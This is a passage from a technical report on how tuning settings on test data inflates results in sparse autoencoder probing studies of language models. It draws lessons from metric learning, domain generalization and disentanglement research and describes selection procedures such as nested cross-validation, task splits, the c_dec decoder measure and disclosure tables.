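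Two probes that are each 85% accurate would agree on 74.5% of examples if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 95%, ρ would be about 0.8, and the expected inflation in the best score among 50 configurations tested on 300 examples would fall from 4.6 to 2.1 points. For studies that report AUC, the researcher can instead resample the examples many times, recompute every configuration's AUC on each resample, and correlate the configurations' AUCs across resamples.

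This needs no new training or labels and works on validation data. Agreement would be most informative if reported separately for pairs from the same layer, pairs from different layers and pairs that differ only in seed. The baseline's settings need the same measurement, since the comparison between SAEs and the baseline depends on how much each side's results are inflated.

### Why stable SAE rankings don't settle the comparison with a baseline

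Suppose a researcher compares five SAE designs, tries the same ten combinations of dictionary size and L0 for each, and reports each design's best test score. All five scores are too high, but probably by similar amounts, so the ranking is likely to be right unless some designs are nearly tied. Under similar conditions, only two of 40 networks moved in the ranking.

The claim that SAEs beat a baseline is about a different gap:

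reported lead = true lead + (SAE inflation − baseline inflation)

If the best SAE probe has a true accuracy of 84.0% and an inflation of 1.2 points, its reported accuracy is 85.2%. A logistic regression on raw activations might have a true accuracy of 84.5% and an inflation of only 0.2 points, because its few penalty strengths give almost the same answers, so it would score 84.7%. The SAE would then seem better by half a point when it is actually worse by half a point. This could happen even if the ranking of the five SAE designs were correct and reproducible.

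The result that 18 of 40 networks overtook a rival is therefore more relevant to such claims. It applies most directly when a researcher tunes SAEs on the test set but copies the baseline's score from a paper that tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues consider it reasonable to compare two test-tuned methods if the researchers disclose the tuning. Comparing SAEs with baselines this way would also require searches that inflate both scores equally, which an equal number of tries doesn't guarantee.

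This objection applies less to the negative results on SAE probing, because most of the selection on test data in those studies favoured the SAE probes.

### Metric learning

In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Papers reported steady and often large improvements. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that in most of these papers, researchers trained on half of a dataset's classes and tested on the other half, with no validation set. They checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value.

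Musgrave and colleagues reran 14 methods with the same pretrained network and image processing. For each method, they tried 50 settings of the loss function, chosen by an algorithm that learns from earlier results, and scored them by cross-validation on the training classes only. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the test results. For some of the methods, the table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

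| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On the bird images, the contrastive loss from 2006 beat every newer method. On the other two datasets, some newer methods were better by 3 or 4 points, a relative improvement of less than 5%. Many of the original papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the same loss.

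Tuning on the test set can hardly explain all of that difference. Fregonara and colleagues measured an inflation of at most 2.8 points, though years of adaptive tuning by a whole field could produce more. Weak baselines were probably the bigger cause. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the older methods' low scores to a 2016 paper that used a badly chosen setting and only a fraction of the available image pairs. Later papers kept copying its numbers. Some papers also gave their own method a better network than the older methods had. On the bird images, one popular network scored 41.1% before any metric learning and another 48.7%.

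The rerun corrected all of these flaws at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Its general conclusion has held up, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses it as an example of how unfair evaluation can harm a field. For SAE research, this means a carefully protected test set is not enough unless researchers also put comparable effort into the baseline.

### Domain generalization

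A classifier trained on photographs may fail on cartoons. Domain generalization methods train a model on several kinds of data, or domains, with the goal of performing well on an unseen one. The obvious baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training domains and trains a network in the ordinary way.

It is hard to choose settings for such a method because there is no validation data from the unseen domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some papers didn't describe how their settings were chosen, so they may have used test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, trying 20 random configurations for each method and test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and applied three selection rules to the same searches. One used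 held-out examples from the training domains. Another left out each training domain in turn and used it for validation. The third, which they call an oracle, used labelled examples from the test domain.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and three of its rivals.

| Method | Training domains | Left-out domain | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
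| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

IRM, which is designed to learn features that support the same classifier in every domain, was a point worse than ERM under the first rule and slightly better under the oracle. Two of the eight other methods beat ERM under the first rule and five did under the oracle, but none beat it by more than a point under either rule. Comparing IRM tuned with the oracle to ERM tuned under the first rule would have put IRM 2.2 points ahead.

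IRM's reversal comes from a single dataset, in which the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its label. Oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy there from 51.8% to 70.2%, while ERM's rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM still trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points under oracle selection. Averaging over many tasks can therefore hide a large effect of the selection rule on one of them.

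Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the oracle's settings on a fifth of the test domain's examples and computed the final score on the rest, so its gains were real and not selection bias in the usual sense. But they depended on labels from a domain that was supposed to be unseen. SAE studies can have the same problem, because a separate test set avoids this bias in the score, but the SAE is still chosen using labels.

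Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Later researchers accepted much of this but disagreed about the right rule. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization (2022)* argues that validation on the training domains favours models that rely on misleading clues, because those clues still work in those domains, so the reported scores of many methods may be too low. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization (2023)* keeps validation on the training domains to prevent leaks but questions whether it is the best rule. It also extends the idea of an oracle to methods that claim not to need subgroup labels but use them to select a model. An SAE advertised as unsupervised but selected by task accuracy fits the same description.

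### Disentanglement

The closest parallel to SAEs is the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations. A network learns to describe each image with a short list of numbers, and researchers hope each number will correspond to one property, such as an object's shape, size or position. As with SAEs, the training uses no labels, but researchers need labels to check whether it worked.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the true properties are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing their overall distribution. A network that sees only the images can't distinguish the true properties from the mixtures, because both would produce the same data.

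SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at a time. The theorem doesn't rule out methods whose assumptions match the data, so the proof doesn't show that SAEs must fail.

The experiments are more relevant. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers couldn't find a way to identify them without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always rate the same models as good.

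*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives two reasons, in a study of unsupervised methods, not to choose the model with the highest score on a labelled measure. First, a researcher who has labels should compare the result with methods that train on labels. Second, finding one setting and one seed with a high score proves only that a good model exists, which doesn't help someone without labels to find it. Both arguments apply to SAEs with little change, although a researcher who wants an SAE for a particular labelled task is in a better position because they already have the labels.

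In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labels are needed to pick a good model. They trained groups of 36 models, with six settings and six seeds, picked the best of each group using 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and evaluated the models on 10,000 separate images. With two of the three selection measures they tried, 100 labels were enough to identify good models, and the method still worked when a tenth of the labels were random. The third measure needed closer to 1,000 labels unless the labels were coarse.

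So a small amount of supervision was enough to make the unsupervised methods work. But the results were better still, both on the disentanglement measures and on later tasks, when the researchers used the labels for training instead of selection. Because labels can be more useful in training, if an SAE study uses 100 labelled examples to choose its SAE, a fair baseline should be able to train on the same 100 examples.

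## Ways to choose settings without spoiling the evaluation

Researchers can use labeled examples to train a probe, choose an SAE or measure the final result. The choice of SAE doesn't inflate the final score as long as no example used to make that choice is also used to measure the result. There are several ways to meet this condition, and the best one for a study depends mostly on how many labels the researchers have and whether they can train new SAEs.

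### A validation set and a single test

Suppose a task has 1,000 labelled examples and the researcher wants to search the grid of 50 SAEs from the earlier example. The standard procedure is:

1. Split the examples once, into 500 for training, 200 for validation and 300 for testing.
2. For each SAE, rank the latents and fit a probe on the training examples.
3. Score all 50 probes on the validation examples and keep the best.
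4. Score that probe on the test examples and report the result.

If all 50 probes have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the highest validation score will average about 86.8%. The chosen probe's test score will average 85%, because the researcher didn't use the test examples to choose it. Validation uses 200 labels that could have gone into training, but the researcher can refit the chosen probe on all 700 before testing it.

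The validation set can still lead to a bad choice, and this is more likely with more candidates. Suppose a baseline has a true accuracy of 86% and every SAE probe has 85%, with the same correlation between errors. The table shows how often at least one SAE probe beats the baseline on 200 validation examples.

| SAE probes in the pool | Chance that one is chosen over the better baseline | Average loss in true accuracy |
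|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.2 points |
| 6 | 50% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 82% | 0.8 points |

The test score correctly reflects this loss, so the evaluation is sound, but a reader could mistake a poor choice for a poor method. A researcher can reduce this weakness in the quiver-of-arrows rule by using other data to choose one SAE probe, then comparing only that probe with the baseline.

Validation also fails when the test data come from a different distribution than the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. This latent would have scored well on any validation set of English sentences.

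The rule to score the test set only once is hard to keep. If a researcher gets a disappointing result and goes back to try max-pooling, the next test score is no longer independent of the researcher's choices. Thresholdout and the Ladder allow repeated use of the test set, but few probing tasks have enough examples for them.

### Nested cross-validation when labels are few

With 200 labels in total, a three-way split leaves too few examples in each part. With 40 test examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 5.6 points. Nested cross-validation uses all 200 examples for testing, and no example influences the choice of the probe that is tested on it.

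The outer loop divides the examples into five groups of 40 and sets one group aside. The inner loop divides the other 160 into five groups of 32. For each of the 50 SAEs, the researcher uses 128 examples to rank the latents and fit a probe, scores the probe on the remaining 32, and repeats this until each group of 32 has been used for scoring once. The researcher then selects the SAE with the highest average score, refits its probe on all 160 examples, and scores it on the 40 set aside. After five rounds of the outer loop, every example has been used for testing once.

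This procedure estimates accuracy but doesn't produce a single SAE, since each of the five rounds may select a different one. To get one, the researcher runs the inner loop again on all 200 examples. The table shows how many probes must be fitted when trying one penalty strength per SAE and when trying ten.

| Stage | One penalty strength | Ten penalty strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loops (5 × 5 × number of settings) | 1,250 | 12,500 |
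| Refits on 160 examples | 5 | 5 |
| Final choice and refit on all 200 | 251 | 2,501 |
| Total | 1,506 | 15,006 |

Each fit is a small logistic regression, so even this many fits take little compute. The slow steps, running the language model on the 200 texts and passing the activations through the 50 SAEs, happen only once. The SAEs don't need retraining for each fold, because their training used no labels. The ranking of latents does use labels, so the researcher must repeat it in every fit. Ranking the latents once on all 200 examples would leak the test labels into every probe.

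The standard error of the result is roughly 2.5 points, less than half that of a 40-example test set. The winners' inner scores would be about 2 points too high if all the SAEs were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, but the result doesn't use those scores. The estimate tends to be slightly low because each tested probe was trained on 160 examples instead of 200. It applies to the whole procedure of searching the grid and fitting the winner, not to one particular SAE.

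Examples from the same document must all go into the same group. Otherwise the probe is tested on text it has partly seen, which can make the estimate too high. The estimate also becomes too high if the researcher changes the grid after seeing the outer scores.

Cross-validation on very few labels can choose settings badly even when it leaves the test data untouched. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) used it to choose prompts for retrieving facts, such as a person's birthplace, from nine language models. Each kind of fact had about 12 candidate prompts and only five labelled examples. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Choosing this way also had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. A researcher with five labels might do as well by fixing one SAE in advance.

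### Choosing on some tasks and reporting on others

A researcher with a collection of 113 tasks could also split the tasks themselves, choosing the SAE with the best average score on 38 development tasks and reporting its results on the other 75. Probes for the 75 tasks still need training labels, but the choice of SAE uses none of them. Unlike splitting the examples of a single task, this tests whether a good choice for some concepts is a good choice for others. Anyone who downloads an SAE because it did well on a published benchmark relies on this being true. Choosing L0 and k this way would also have strengthened Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of their choice with a rule of thumb.

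The main drawback of splitting the tasks is lost precision. Suppose the gap between an SAE probe and a baseline varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.28 points over 113 tasks and 0.35 over 75. The choice of settings is less precise still, because a difference between two SAEs that varies as much would have a standard error of about 0.5 points over 38 tasks. To avoid losing tasks, the researcher can split the collection into five groups, choose settings on four, report on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for reporting. This is nested cross-validation with tasks in place of examples.

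Splitting the tasks at random would inflate the chosen SAE's score on the held-out tasks, because many of the tasks are closely related. The collection has three tasks about athletes' sports, three about New York boroughs and three about American time zones. An SAE chosen for recognising basketball players has an advantage at recognising baseball players, particularly if both tasks use the same list of names. Related tasks should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

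PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a Python package containing the 113 tasks, makes the split easy to carry out. It runs SAE probes and baselines in the same way and saves a separate results file for each dataset, so the researcher only has to leave the files for the reporting tasks closed until the choice is final. Someone who has already read papers about all 113 tasks can't fully keep the reporting tasks from influencing the choice, since the finding that a higher L0 helps comes partly from those tasks.

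Using the same settings for every task also gives up any real benefit from choosing them separately for each task. The choice of layer is the clearest example, because Odonnat and colleagues found that sentiment tasks did better at an earlier layer and several other tasks did better at the final one. A researcher could use the development tasks to choose one layer for each type of task, as long as the types are fixed before anyone sees the results.

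### Choosing L0 from the decoder

The procedures so far all use labels from somewhere. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso propose a way to choose L0 that needs only the SAE's decoder. It relies on their finding that an L0 that is too low or too high makes the SAE mix features together. When many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike, and this is easy to measure:

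c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(d_i, d_j)|

Here h is the dictionary size, d_i is the direction of latent i, and the sum covers every pair of different latents. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Suppose two latents represent unrelated features at right angles to each other, and training adds a third feature g to both. If each direction then has a component of 0.3 along g, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

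To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs of the same size on the same layer with a range of L0 values, calculates c_dec for each, and looks for the L0 where it is lowest. Training the SAEs takes most of the compute, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, which a graphics card can handle easily.

The researchers first tried this on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. Over five seeds, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11. Reconstruction error would have been misleading, because at an L0 of 5 a trained SAE with badly mixed latents had a lower error (2.73) than an SAE they built by hand from the correct features (4.88). c_dec still worked roughly when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions, and when the SAE had only 25 latents.

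The results were less clear on real language models. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using three seeds for every L0. For the Llama model, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range of higher values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the "elbow" just before the steep rise was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing performance on the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues also peaked. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

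The measure is therefore better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't help choose a layer or dictionary size, since the argument for it compares SAEs of the same size on the same activations. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training. This worked well on artificial data, but the method needed a lot of tuning on real models.

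### Reconstruction targets

A simpler rule is to decide in advance how well the SAE should reconstruct its input. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried various training settings and kept the SAE whose explained variance was closest to 90%. They did this before testing whether the SAEs could detect concepts, so the task labels did not influence the choice.

A fixed target for explained variance stops the search from drifting towards the largest and least sparse SAE, as it does when a researcher only minimises error, but the target is arbitrary. The four Gemma 2 2B SAEs compared at the start of the report explain between 75.5% and 82.3% of the variance. A 90% target would therefore select the one with the lowest error, which has 64k latents and an L0 of 72, while an 80% target would select the one with 16k latents and an L0 of 82. Mixed features also improve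 reconstruction when L0 is too low, so a rule based on reconstruction can't detect the problem that c_dec was designed to find.

*Sparse but Wrong* discusses two further methods. One, minimum description length, favours the SAE that allows the shortest description of the data. It can compare only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it can't choose an L0 for a given dictionary size. The other activates latents for each input until their combined length is close to that of the activation vector. This tends to give a very high L0 and adds another setting to choose.

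### Whether labels return through the proxy

The evidence from artificial data involves no task labels, because the researchers knew the true features. In the language model evidence, however, the curve alone gives only weak grounds for choosing the elbow over the minimum for layer 5 of Gemma. The main reason to prefer the elbow is that probing accuracy peaks there, and measuring that accuracy required labels for more than a hundred tasks.

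The probing tasks in effect served as development tasks for the elbow rule, so a researcher who applies the rule to those same tasks overstates the case by calling the choice unsupervised. The bias is probably tiny, because the labels determined only how to read the curve and the scores were averages over many tasks. Using the rule on a new model and new concepts is fair, and the results would show whether it generalizes.

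*Sparse but Wrong* recommends using c_dec together with sparse probing when labels are available, and argues that c_dec is most useful when they are not, as with SAEs for biology or chemistry models. In those fields c_dec may be the only practical guide, but researchers also have no easy way to check whether it led them to good settings.

### A separate pilot seed

Choosing L0 on one training run and reporting results from others removes a different source of luck, the random seed. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* for two standard designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which they compared with their own new design, BeFOND. They chose the L0 values in a pilot run with seed 0, then trained new SAEs with seeds 1 to 5 and reported the averages. After the pilot, this took 80 training runs, covering two designs, four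 dictionary sizes, two L0 values for each and five seeds.

If an L0 did well in the pilot because seed 0 happened to produce one very useful latent, the new seeds are unlikely to produce a similar one. But if the pilot and final scores come from the same examples, an L0 that happens to suit those examples will keep its advantage in all five later runs. The pilot should therefore use validation data or development tasks.

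A single pilot run may also lead to a poor choice, especially if the metric varies as much between seeds as one-latent probing on five datasets does. The 113-dataset version is a safer basis. Researchers who rely on downloaded SAEs mostly can't use this method, because few releases include more than one seed.

Vafaii and colleagues slightly weakened the separation between choosing settings and evaluating them in their main comparison, where they showed each standard design at whichever of its two L0 values had the higher reported accuracy. With 16k latents, accuracy at the two values differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The choice favoured BeFOND's competitors, so it can't explain BeFOND's lead in one-latent accuracy, which was 0.3 points with 16k latents and 1.5 points with 524k. BeFOND also has settings, several of which change with dictionary size, and these need to be chosen separately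 from the evaluation too.

### Equal budgets and the whole grid

A paper can also make the choice matter less by reporting results for other settings as well as the best one. The same paper lists the results of 40 Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives one-latent accuracy over the 113 tasks for the sparsest and the least sparse SAE of each size.

| Dictionary size | Lowest L0 | Accuracy | Highest L0 | Accuracy |
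|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 22 | 73.4% | 445 | 77.3% |
| 32k | 12 | 71.8% | 360 | 77.5% |
| 65k | 21 | 73.6% | 297 | 77.9% |
| 131k | 12 | 71.1% | 264 | 78.1% |
| 262k | 11 | 70.7% | 243 | 77.3% |
| 524k | 22 | 71.3% | 227 | 77.4% |
| 1M | 19 | 70.3% | 207 | 77.9% |

The whole grid shows that dictionary size makes little difference at high L0, while raising L0 gains 4 to 8 points. This effect of L0 is much stronger than Karvonen and colleagues found with their own SAEs and tasks. A paper that reported only the best SAE would make 131k look like the right size, even though its lead over the next best is less than 0.3 points, which is within the noise Chanin measured for this metric.

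The grid also allows a rough check of the c_dec method, which put the best L0 for JumpReLU SAEs on this layer at about 250 to 300. Consistent with this estimate, accuracy keeps rising well past an L0 of 100 at every dictionary size. With 16k latents, accuracy is higher at an L0 of 445 than at 176, although a small dictionary should need a lower L0. The grid has no SAE between those two values, so the peak could be anywhere in that range or above it.

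When a full table is impractical, a curve can show how the result depends on the amount of searching. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score after n random tries:

E(n) = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v that the researcher has already observed, so the calculation needs no new experiments. F(v) is the share of configurations that scored v or less, and G(v) is the share that scored less than v, so the bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws is exactly v. If five SAEs score 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88%, the expected best is 84% after one try and 85.6% after two.

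In one example, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a movie review task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, and the neural network did with more. A researcher could therefore have made either method look better by choosing the number of tries.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derive an unbiased one. For the five SAEs, the original formula gives 85.6%, but it allows the same SAE to be drawn twice, which wastes a try. Averaging over all pairs of different SAEs gives 86.0%.

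A more serious problem for SAE comparisons is that the curve of best validation score against n, the number of configurations tried, rises even if every configuration is equally good, because the highest validation score tends to overstate accuracy. With 300 validation examples and errors correlated at 0.9 between configurations, it would rise by 0.8 points after five tries and 1.5 points after 50. A better version would draw n configurations, choose the one with the highest validation score, record its test score, and average over many draws. This curve would be flat for equally good SAEs.

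Both versions assume random draws, so they don't describe a researcher who adjusts settings by hand. They also depend on what is in the grid, since adding poor configurations lowers the whole curve. When a paper compares two methods at the same n, the baseline's tries should include other layers, classifiers and ways of pooling tokens, not just fifty values of the penalty strength.

### Counting the labels used for tuning

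Some researchers would object that this caution misrepresents how people use SAEs. A practitioner with labels will use them to pick the best SAE, just as they would to set the penalty of a logistic regression. On this view, tuning is part of the method, and a study that forbids it tests a weaker version that nobody would deploy.

A practitioner can use any number of labels to choose an SAE, as long as the final score comes from separate examples, the study counts the labels used for choosing, and the baseline gets the same number of labels. Suppose a study trains SAE probes on 20 examples and uses another 300 to choose among 50 SAEs. The study has used 320 labels, so the fair baseline is a probe on the raw activations that can split the same 320 between training and tuning in whatever way works best.

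Perez and colleagues made the same argument about few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Many papers had reported impressive results from a few examples after using large validation sets to choose the prompt. They argue that such methods should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the training and validation examples combined. Methods whose settings are chosen on other datasets belong, in their view, to a separate category and shouldn't be compared directly with methods that use only one dataset.

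Perez and colleagues also found that prompts chosen with only five labeled examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts, which were chosen with extra held-out labels. They seem to have chosen and scored the best prompts on the same examples, so part of this gap may be selection bias.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) showed that a well-configured method can do well without any validation set. Schick and Schütze found that combining several prompts, instead of relying on one, was crucial to their method's performance. SAE researchers could likewise combine SAEs instead of choosing one. Gadgil and colleagues pooled the latents of SAEs trained with different seeds and found that this could detect concepts better than one larger SAE with the same number of latents. Pooling removes the need to choose a seed, but a probe must then find its latents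 in a bigger dictionary.

The labels used to choose an SAE are harder to count when they come from other tasks. A practitioner who downloads an SAE that did well on public tasks uses none of their own labels to choose it. It therefore makes more sense to report labels from the task itself and labels from other tasks separately than to treat the labels from all 113 datasets as the practitioner's own. It also makes sense to choose the baseline's layer and penalty on the other tasks. Any count will miss some labels. Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone had designed the more elaborate few-shot methods without checking validation scores, and people who developed SAE designs while benchmarks were available probably checked their scores too.

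The defence of tuning applies only to people who have labels. If a paper recommends SAEs for discovering concepts nobody has thought to label, an SAE picked by task accuracy doesn't represent what users will get. A typical SAE from the grid, or one chosen by a rule that needs no labels, would be more representative.

### What a paper should disclose

Most of this information already exists by the end of a project, so disclosing it takes little effort, but papers rarely report all of it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their own reporting recommendations, and none followed all of them. An SAE probing study could report the information in a short table.

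| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| SAEs tried | 50: five layers, two sizes, five L0 values, one checkpoint and one seed each |
| SAEs tried and dropped earlier | Six from another release, on two tasks |
| How the SAE was chosen | Highest validation accuracy, separately for each task |
| Labels per task | 500 for training, 200 for choosing, 300 for the final score |
| Labels from other tasks | None |
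| Baseline search | Five layers, two classifiers, ten penalty strengths, on the same examples |
| Agreement between configurations | Two SAE probes give the same answer on 95% of examples, two baselines on 98% |
| Test set use | Once per method, after all settings were final |
| Full results | Validation and test scores for all 50 SAEs, computed after the choice |

The second and eighth rows depend on the researcher's memory unless someone keeps a log from the start. They are also the rows a reader can't reconstruct from published code, which usually contains only the final experiment.
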